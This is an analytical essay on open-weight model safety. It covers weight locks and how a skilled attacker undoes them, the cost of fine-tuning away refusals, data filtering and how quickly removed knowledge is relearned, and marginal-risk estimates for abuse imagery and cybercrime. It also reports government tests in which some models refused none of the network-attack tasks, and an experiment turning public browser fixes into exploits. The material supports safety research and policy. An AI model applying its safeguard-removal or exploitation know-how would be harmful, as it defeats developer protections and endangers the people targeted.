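An earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, described the idea as a lock. It reports a proof that a developer can control the speed of training through the singular values alone. The guarantee applies to training the weights as the developer released them, and does not cover someone who rearranges the model first. The lock also blocks training for every purpose, so the hospital could no longer fine-tune the model on its notes. That removes one of the main reasons to publish weights. The paper compares the lock to digital rights management, which restricts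 copying of films and games and is backed by laws against circumvention.

The later paper proves that an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it. Let *M* be the largest singular value in the model. By making the model up to *k* times larger, the attacker can reduce *M* to its *k*th root. If the developer has inflated *M* to a million, a model twice the size brings it down to 1,000, and one three times the size brings it down to 100. The developer can easily square *M*, but the attacker can then reach the same reduced value by doubling *k*. Rosati and colleagues conclude that SpecDef can prevent accidents and slow down unskilled attackers, but can't provide security against a skilled one.

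The proof assumes that the input data are bounded and that the parts of the network between the matrices can't magnify numbers without limit. Under these assumptions, inflating the matrices is the only way to increase the curvature indefinitely without changing the model's answers. The attack therefore works against every lock of this type, including future ones.

Rosati and colleagues go further and apply their result to any defence that works by slowing harmful training, relying partly on earlier research suggesting that the other ways to slow training are impractical. TAR and SEAM also change what the model has learned, so the theorem alone doesn't show that they must fail. The case against TAR rests mainly on experiments, and it is still unclear whether SEAM fails.

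In May 2026, researchers at Apple published a new design for locking a model's weights (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*), meant for cases where a developer's worries about unauthorised changes outweigh the benefits of letting people adapt the model.

### What a higher cost of removal achieves

If no defence is unbreakable, developers can still hope to make tampering too expensive to be worthwhile. The difficulty is that only one person has to pay. Suppose, for illustration, that removing a model's safeguards costs $200, about what Lermen and colleagues budgeted for Llama 2, and that the person who does it shares the result with 10,000 others. The cost per user is

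$200 ÷ 10,000 = $0.02.

A defence that makes removal a hundred times more expensive raises the total to $20,000 and the cost per user to $2. That hundredfold increase is far more than the three- to sevenfold increase in steps that Rosati and colleagues measured for TAR, but it would deter hardly anyone who can download the shared copy.

The comparison with safes fails for the same reason. A safe that resists for fifteen minutes is useful because somebody may arrive in that time, and because a burglar has to break into each safe separately. Nobody interrupts a person working on a private copy of a model, and once they remove the safeguards, they can share the modified model with everyone.

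Defenders of this research reply that an average cost of $2 is misleading. Somebody has to spend the $20,000 first, and will struggle to get it back by selling a file that buyers can copy for free. Until someone does, everybody has only the protected model. If the model is good at hacking, a delay of a few months could be valuable, because software companies could use the model to find and repair their own flaws before criminals had an unrestricted version. Henderson and colleagues recommended task blocking only as one layer among several. Qi and colleagues criticise such defences but accept that they may raise the cost for some attackers.

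The skill needed to remove safeguards is also a barrier. Many people who would misuse a model without safeguards couldn't remove them themselves, and if a defence defeats the standard methods, they have to wait for an expert to find a way around it. This barrier is likely to shrink. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that if an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance becomes mostly a matter of cost.

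The strength of the defenders' reply depends on who else wants the safeguard removed. Many people want refusals removed, including novelists, hobbyists and security companies, and they already share thousands of models altered in this way. Because refusal behaves much like a single general habit, a copy made for writing violent fiction will probably also help a fraudster. Making refusals harder to remove may delay the first such copy of a new model, but probably not for long when so many people want one.

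Few hobbyists, however, have any reason to restore knowledge that was removed from a model, such as how to make viruses more dangerous, so a terrorist group that wanted it might have to do the work itself. In the illustration, the group would pay the full $20,000 instead of $2, which a well-funded group could afford but a lone attacker might not. It would also need suitable training material, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be. Tamper resistance is therefore likely to be more useful for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model than for protecting its refusals.

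## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of a model?

Data filtering, which removes material on a dangerous subject before training, should be harder to undo than refusal training. A handful of examples can remove a model's refusals, which exposes information already in the model. If the model was never trained on the subject, someone would have to add that training, and covering a field of science takes many more examples.

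Unlearning means removing knowledge from a finished model, but fine-tuning often reverses it quickly. Filtering the training data avoids that problem, but a model trained on a wide range of ordinary biology already has the vocabulary and many of the principles, so it may have only a small part of the filtered material left to learn.

### Deep Ignorance

Researchers from EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran the best-known test of data filtering, *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on the whole collection of text, and the others on versions without material related to biological threats. The models were otherwise alike, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

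The full filter works in stages:

1. A language model extracts specialist terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject and checks that each is relevant. This produces a list of 6,178 terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of web documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training set.
3. A small AI classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and scores how likely each is to concern the dangerous subject.
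4. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold.

The word search takes very little computing, and the classifier has to process only about one document in twelve. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and discards every document the word search flags.

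The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions related to biological threats, like those in the tests of TAR. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version that hides the options from the model. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and picks the highest, so the model can't compare the answers.

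| Model | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They still beat guessing when they could see the options, perhaps because they could rule out implausible answers, but their margin was a little over 40 per cent smaller than the unfiltered model's. Filtering hardly changed general ability.

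The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by training them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. For comparison, they gave other models circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a finished model's internal response to a subject. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering as long as nobody changed the weights. Once the weights were changed, filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the defences that developers add after training. Even fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge.

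### The price of putting the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of ten thousand steps costs about $50, and that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the effect of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

The text may be the larger expense. *Deep Ignorance* took its papers and questions from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make and that its creators deliberately kept fairly harmless. Collecting real weapons knowledge would probably take more expertise, and a group with that expertise needs the model less. But as with refusals, only one group has to do the work if it is willing to share the result.

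*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the missing knowledge slowed relearning at all. SpecDef showed that the arrangement of a model's weights also affects how fast it learns. The paper reports that rearranging the weights of the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model reproduces, with little effort, the apparent tamper resistance of the strictly filtered one. It also argues that removing a set of documents leaves related knowledge for an attacker to build on. If this is right, the 10,000-step result applies only to one way of attacking one set of models, and a developer can't promise the same resistance for the next model. The scores before tampering still show that the filtered models knew less.

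### Supplied documents and discarded text

A filtered model can still use a document that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model with a search tool might find the paper without the user's help.

Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections did best across the range of attacks, but no combination of protections stopped someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document.

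The researchers point out that a person who can search for a paper can read it without a model, so the model may provide limited extra help. This argument is most convincing when the reader is already a biologist, because a novice may get a good deal of help from a model that explains a paper they couldn't follow. For a hosted model, the same weakness could be useful, since the provider could keep the knowledge in a separate library and open it only to customers it trusts.

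Filters also discard a lot of harmless text. In a test that included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents that the word search flagged had nothing to do with the dangerous subject. The strict filter removed 8.4 per cent of web documents, compared with 0.9 per cent when the researchers removed only those that the classifier scored above one half. By that measure, the strict filter discarded about eight probably harmless documents for each relevant one. The loss could make a model less useful to someone who develops vaccines, and general exams would not necessarily detect this.

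The researchers also tried mixing scientific papers that an AI had rewritten to be wrong into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

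The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and had far less training than commercial models of the same size. Filtering out dangerous text could work better or worse on larger models. A larger model learns more from such text, so it loses more when the text is missing, but it may also relearn the subject faster.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied this by training models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their filter can hide a few words in a document and keep the rest, whereas a document filter must keep or discard the whole of an article on growing vegetables that mentions food poisoning in one sentence.

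They expressed the effect as a slowdown. Let *C* be the computing used to train a filtered model, and *C*′ the computing at which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well. The slowdown is

*C* / *C*′.

For the largest models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token filtering, and both figures grew with model size. The token-filtered model scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Its performance dropped slightly in biology but not noticeably in subjects far from medicine.

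An attacker doesn't have to make up that 7,000-fold difference, because fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on everything else. Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text to bring the largest token-filtered model up to the unfiltered model's level as they needed for a model with unlearning. For document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as much as for unlearning. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training.

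Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made refusals easier to teach, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject could fail to recognise it. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more ordinary questions. They suggest that the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

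Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models for research, and developers often publish the weights. Leaving out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. But further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model, which has three billion weights.

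Most of the missing protein data is public, so an attacker would not have to pay to assemble it. Larger models needed more training to recover the missing knowledge, because they had more to relearn and this outweighed their faster learning. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that society may also need to control access to the data or the models. Their tests measured the models' skill at prediction and did not directly measure their ability to cause harm.

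In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. Filtering lowered the model's score on related questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a loss of a third of its lead over guessing. They found no significant loss in general ability. The effect on the related questions was smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse it.

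Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents, using examples written by an AI. The most accurate took too much computation to run on every document, so they used it to double-check what a less demanding classifier had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect the filter failed because real documents differ too much from the AI-written examples. A developer may discover such a failure only after a long training run, and may then have to start again.

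### Alternatives to leaving the text out

If a developer filters virology out of the training data, the model can't help anyone with the subject, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to produce models with and without such knowledge from one training run. They add a small module to the network for each restricted subject. Text on virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network, so much of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. The developer can then remove that module for some users and keep it for others. Roland and colleagues relate this to least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles.

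A developer could use the method to publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted scientists as a hosted service. In models of up to five billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and both had a larger effect in larger models. The evidence on tampering is more limited, because Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million used in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

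Another approach is to train the model to do worse on the dangerous subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted ordinary training with steps that made the model worse at predicting it. For a model with one billion weights, restoring the lost skill then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The gain is large for a simple addition, but it was measured on a small model and a harmless subject. The result also fits the argument that relearning speed depends on more than which documents a model was trained on.

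### Why did filtering seem to do little in gpt-oss?

The main counterevidence comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI says it filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

In OpenAI's pre-release tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. They trained both to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models knew. They expected gpt-oss-120b to do worse on biology, but the two performed about equally well. The researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

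This is weaker evidence against filtering than it first appears, because halving a dataset is very different from removing it. If 40 documents explain a technique, a model trained on 20 of them can still learn it. The comparison also tests only the halving, because Wallace and colleagues don't say that o4-mini was trained without the filters for hazardous knowledge. o4-mini is also a separate model that may differ in many other ways, while *Deep Ignorance* compared models that were alike except for the filter.

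Other differences make the gpt-oss result more worrying. The model has 17 times as many weights as those in *Deep Ignorance*, was trained on trillions of tokens, and had extensive training in reasoning. Some of OpenAI's biology tests require the model to find out what went wrong in an experiment, which a good reasoner may be able to do from general biology. Filtering out facts might therefore weaken such a model less than a small one that can only recall them. An experiment with two large reasoning models, one filtered and one not, would help settle this but would be expensive.

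Casper and colleagues think the two results together suggest that filtering can work but depends on the details. Two of them led the *Deep Ignorance* research, so they have a stake in that reading, though it is consistent with how mild OpenAI's cuts were. They add that developers rarely publish the details needed for a precise comparison, such as how much data they removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a typically brief description of filtering. The model's developer removed adult content and personal data, and postponed filters for individual harms until future training.

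Wallace and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that if doubling the biology text makes little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss-120b on more of it. But that would be a reason to think the model is hard to improve, not evidence that it lacks biological knowledge.

### Which kinds of harm suit filtering?

Filtering works best on subjects that depend on precise facts from a small share of documents, such as specialised virology, and much less well on attitudes. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained models on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* tested one of these models and found it only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than an unfiltered model, and considerably more vulnerable to one type of jailbreak.

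The researchers suspect that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. Insults are made of common words, and a model trained only on polite text still learns most of them. Some exposure to abuse may help a model recognise and reject it. In virology, by contrast, a model that complies with a harmful request is of little use if it lacks the relevant knowledge. These tests used models with only 1.7 billion weights, so the contrast may be less sharp in larger ones.

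Casper and colleagues judge that removing entire scientific fields protects more durably than removing narrow topics. If a developer removes only one technique, the model may be able to work it out from the related knowledge that remains. Removing the whole field prevents this, but it also makes the model less useful to every honest user who works in that field.

Computer security is an especially hard case because attackers and defenders study the same flaws. A program that finds weaknesses in a company's software is equally useful to the employee who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. Roland and colleagues put cybersecurity papers in a separate module. This separates the subject from the rest of the model, but it doesn't separate attack from defence, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. A developer that cuts hacking data, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.1 Pro,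 should therefore check how well the model still finds and repairs flaws. Filtering helps even less against a fraudster who wants a polite business email, because the only relevant knowledge is how to write one.

When harmful and harmless knowledge overlap this much, some researchers prefer to label dangerous text instead of deleting it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a marker before hazardous sentences during training, so that the model keeps the science and learns what to refuse. This may suit a hosted model, but for open weights it loses the main advantage of filtering. Chen and colleagues note that models trained with such labels still acquire the harmful knowledge, and a jailbreak may bring it out.

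Filters can also remove knowledge that people should have access to. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a government could use the same methods to suppress historical events or political viewpoints. Removing a particular event may take only a list of keywords. Users can often recognise a refusal as a restriction, but when a subject has been filtered out, its absence looks like an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. Developers could reduce this danger by publishing a list of the subjects they filter, without publishing the filtered text.

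### Image models and the Thorn commitments

The most developed promises about training data for image models concern sexual images of children. In April 2024, the nonprofits Thorn, which works against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human published *Safety by Design for Generative AI*. Its principles cover the development, release and maintenance of models. Ten companies signed up to them at the start, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models.

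The companies agreed to avoid training data with a known risk of containing abuse images, to detect and remove any such images, and to report confirmed cases to the authorities. They also agreed to address the risk of training a model on both pictures of children and adult sexual content. This last commitment is necessary because an image model can combine things it has seen only separately, so it could generate illegal images even if the developer had removed every one from its training data.

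The developer of a general image model can reduce that risk by leaving out adult sexual content, which most customers would hardly miss. The omission is harder to maintain once the weights are public, because many hobbyists want a model that makes legal adult images, and suitable training pictures are easy to find. The expense of assembling data may protect a filtered language model, but it protects an image model much less.

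The need for checks was clear before the companies signed. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures. Developers had used parts of the list to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, took it down, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

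Outsiders know much less about whether the signatories have kept their promises. The commitments are voluntary, and most of the available evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Deep Ignorance* noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Independent researchers can't just ask for the pictures, because possessing abuse images is a crime in many countries. An outside audit would need a body with legal permission to search for them.

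Cleaner training data helps only with future models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, disappeared from its original page on Hugging Face in August 2024, but by then people had been copying and modifying it for nearly two years.

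## How much harm have open models done, and how much do they add?

How much usefulness a developer should give up for such protections depends on how much harm people do with open-weight models and how much of it they would have done anyway. A fraudster without an open-weight model may use a hosted one or write the scam letter by hand, so a count of incidents can exaggerate how much harm open release adds. The count can also miss many incidents, because developers have no record of what people do with private copies.

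The type and strength of the evidence vary by harm. Charities and police have documented harm from AI-generated sexual images. For hacking, the strongest evidence comes from laboratory tests, which show what a model can do whether or not a criminal has tried it. Most of the debate about biological terrorism concerns forecasts.

### Marginal risk in six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk, the risk that a released model adds to what existing tools make possible. The estimate can depend on whether the model is compared with web search, older software or a hosted model.

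One way to write the quantity is as a difference between two worlds. Let *N* be the number of people who attempt some harm in a year, *p* the share who succeed and *H* the average harm of a success. With 0 for the world without open-weight models and 1 for the world with them, marginal risk is

*N*₁*p*₁*H*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀*H*₀.

A tool that barely improves anyone's results can still do a lot of damage if it leads more people to attempt fraud. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain scam, 10 per cent succeed and each success costs a victim $500. The total loss is $50,000. Open-weight models raise the success rate only to 12 per cent, but they make the scam so easy that 3,000 people attempt it. The loss rises to $180,000, so the marginal risk is $130,000. The marginal risk would have been only $10,000 if the number of fraudsters had stayed at 1,000.

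Kapoor and colleagues divide the estimate into six steps. They worked through two kinds of misuse as things stood in early 2024.

| Step | Sexual images of real people without consent | Automated search for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups, who target people they know and public figures | Lone hackers, small groups and governments |
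| 2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models | People already used photo editors and earlier AI tools; one chat bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020 | Skilled attackers already used automated tools, and need to find only one flaw |
| 3. List the existing defences | Social media platforms can take images down | Several layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws |
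| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Many real incidents; non-experts can make images of a particular person | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open-weight model |
| 5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop | Fairly easily, since defenders can use the same models and know their own systems |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | People will keep misusing models already released, whatever protects later ones | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not change dramatically |

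They judged the marginal risk considerable for the images and low for the search for flaws. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but on its own it doesn't show that open-weight models increased it. Some of the studies also covered different steps, which helps explain why researchers who seemed to be discussing the same risk kept disagreeing.

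The method leaves out the benefits of open release, so it can't settle whether to publish a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and it can understate cumulative harm when people apply it to one release at a time. If each of ten successive models adds 10 per cent to some harm, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, yet the harm ends up 2.6 times as large (1.1¹⁰). Kapoor and colleagues avoid this in the second step by using the risk without any open-weight models as the baseline. A developer defending a particular release has a reason to prefer a baseline that counts last year's models as existing tools.

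### Sexual images: harm on record

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The monthly average rose from 376 to about 1,050. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Some of the images showed children under two (IWF, 2026).

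These images are confirmed, so the harm is not in doubt. The growth rate is less certain, because a charity will find more AI-generated images if it searches harder or gets better at recognising them. The total also covers only still images, while the number of videos is rising noticeably, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

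Children's own reports are a useful check because they don't depend on how hard the charity's analysts search. A British service called Report Remove lets children ask for help removing sexual images of themselves. By early October 2026, it had received 420 reports from children who believed somebody had faked or altered a picture to make it explicit, according to InternetUA, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This increase is much smaller than the increase in the IWF's image count, although many children who could report a picture never do.

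None of these figures shows which program made an image. The argument that open-weight models are responsible for a large share rests on what they make possible. No provider can block requests made to a private copy. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents in which people used open-weight models to make sexual images of real people. Once one person has adapted a model for this purpose and shared it, others can use it with much less skill than photo editing requires.

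Some people would have made such images with older tools, as the bot's 100,000 images show, but those tools did less or needed more skill. Even a picture that shows no real child can do harm by taking up the time of investigators looking for children to rescue. Kapoor and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI-generated material might overwhelm the police.

The marginal risk of the next open image model could still be small. Image models from 2022 were already good enough for this abuse and people still have copies, so withholding a better one does little to prevent it. A new open-weight model that makes convincing video could add much more risk than another image model, because the older models made only still pictures.

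### Cybercrime: 293 days of watching exposed models

Many people who run an open-weight model on their own server leave it reachable by anyone on the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys observed such models for 293 days and published the results in January 2026. They found thousands, many based on models from Meta and Google, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. About 30 per cent of the machines were in China and 20 per cent in the United States.

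The researchers could read the owner's system prompt in roughly a quarter of cases, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity. Across the study, they identified uses including hacking, harassment, scams, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. They also found hundreds of models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed.

The 7.5 per cent applies only to the quarter of models whose system prompts were visible, so about 1.9 per cent of all the models (0.25 × 0.075) had a prompt that was both visible and suspicious. The hidden prompts could be better or worse, and someone running a fraud has a good reason to hide theirs. A system prompt also shows what an owner wanted from a model, but not what it produced or whether anyone lost money. The study can't cover models that outsiders can't reach, and a careful criminal would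 keep outsiders from reaching theirs.

By the standards of the six steps, this is good evidence that people set up open-weight models for harmful purposes, but weak evidence of how much harm these models add, because it doesn't compare them with hosted models or older criminal tools.

The study also found that a stranger can take over an exposed model and use it to send spam or write phishing messages at the owner's expense. This is an ordinary security flaw, and a fail-safe default of refusing outside connections would prevent it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne complained that the industry overlooks this "surplus capacity" in its discussions of security. He described its use as "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

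### Tests of hacking ability

Governments can test what a model could contribute to a crime before one happens. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due to be published. The main test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must work through it without human help.

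Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the previous month, reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models completed it in six and seven. The testers switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

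A second test gave the models 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measured how far they got towards exploiting each one. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The best models achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any of them.

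A model that reaches step 17 has not done half the damage of a complete attack, because the early steps may achieve little by themselves. Ten attempts are also a small sample, and one complete attack among them is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

If the true rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But against a real company, the failed attempts might alert somebody. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

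Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is considerably better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger protection. Claude Mythos 5 is a hosted model with restricted access that Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network that AISI tried. According to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

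Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from this model's training data. The model might have been more dangerous without the cut, but outsiders can't tell how much difference it made because they have no version trained on all the data to compare. Even with the cut, the model matched one of the most tightly controlled American models. A developer's statement that it filtered a subject is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the finished model can do.

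These results cast doubt on the low risk rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave to automated searches for software flaws in 2024. That rating depended on two assumptions. The first was that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and so far they mostly have. Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. The second was that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. This is harder to believe now that at least one open-weight model can break into a simulated network by itself.

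Laboratory evidence of misuse has advanced much further than evidence from actual crimes. This may be because criminals have been slow to adopt the models, or because investigators can study an attack without learning which model helped with it. A real attack also needs a target and a way to profit, which laboratory tests don't measure.

### Terrorism and the case for scepticism

Terrorist groups already use language models for propaganda, translation and transcription. Most known cases have been small and had little effect. Sceptical terrorism researchers argue that the models make existing activities more efficient without giving terrorists a new kind of ability.

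History supports their view, because terrorists have usually preferred weapons that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA built many of its bombs around a Swiss timer made to remind motorists when their parking ran out. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. One of the best-known cases involving a chatbot fits this pattern. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had gone to kill the Queen with a crossbow. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend.

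Sceptics also doubt that more propaganda means more recruits. People join terrorist movements largely through other people, and they ignore most of what they see online. Machine-made material competes for the same limited attention as everything else on the internet. It may even put off followers of a religious movement, who expect guidance from scholars rather than a computer program. Money that governments spend on imagined catastrophes also can't go towards preventing the more ordinary attacks that kill people now.

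The argument is persuasive about propaganda but weaker about weapons. Terrorists avoided complicated weapons partly because these required rare skills. If a model can supply some of those skills, a previously impractical weapon could become more like the cheap, simple ones terrorists prefer. Al-Qaeda's failure shows how hard the work was without such help. As the scam example showed, efficiency alone can also matter if it lets more people make a serious attempt.

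The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak reassurance. If a major attack had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of three years passing without one.

The record of misuse is also biased towards hosted models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) opens with the September 2026 revelation that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support" work on biological weapons. Claude is a hosted model, so the case isn't evidence of harm from open weights. But similar work on a private copy of an open model could go unnoticed until an arrest or an attack.

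The uplift in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark is laboratory evidence about answers, and doesn't show that anyone could carry out an attack with them.

Since the record is so thin, some researchers have turned to structured forecasts. One method is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to its causes. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, Harvard's Belfer Center, October 2026) applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could each contribute, describes two hypothetical attacks, and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

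The pre-mortem's falsifiable predictions are better than vague warnings because readers can later check them against events. They describe how an attack would happen, not how likely one is, so the absence of an attack is not evidence for or against them. Even an attack would provide only one test case, in which several predictions may turn out right or wrong together. For now, the pre-mortem is most useful as a list of decisions that developers and governments could still change.

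### Is the information already online?

The most common defence of open-weight models is that a person could find the same information with a search engine. This defence had good support in biology in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early that year that found language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in getting the information needed for a biological attack.

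Both studies tested much weaker models than those of late 2026, so their results may no longer hold. They also measured access to information. That is mainly what an expert needs, but a novice may also need a model to explain the information.

An experiment on Mozilla's Firefox browser tests the objection more directly. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw, the fixed code becomes public before the update reaches users. Anyone with enough skill can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. Security engineers have long known about this weakness.

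*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned public fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. An attacker could have stolen files and saved passwords from a person just by getting them to visit a malicious web page.

All the information about those flaws was already online, but a criminal who lacked the skill to interpret it couldn't use it. The model supplied that skill and did the work. The objection is therefore right that the facts were public, but that doesn't mean the model added nothing. An expert could have built the same attacks, so the marginal risk comes mostly from people who couldn't have hired one.

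The same distinction applies to other kinds of misuse. A model adds little when someone lacks only a fact they could quickly look up, but it can add a great deal when they lack skill or time. Photographs of people were online long before image models existed, but most of those who now make sexual images from those photographs could not have produced a convincing fake by hand.

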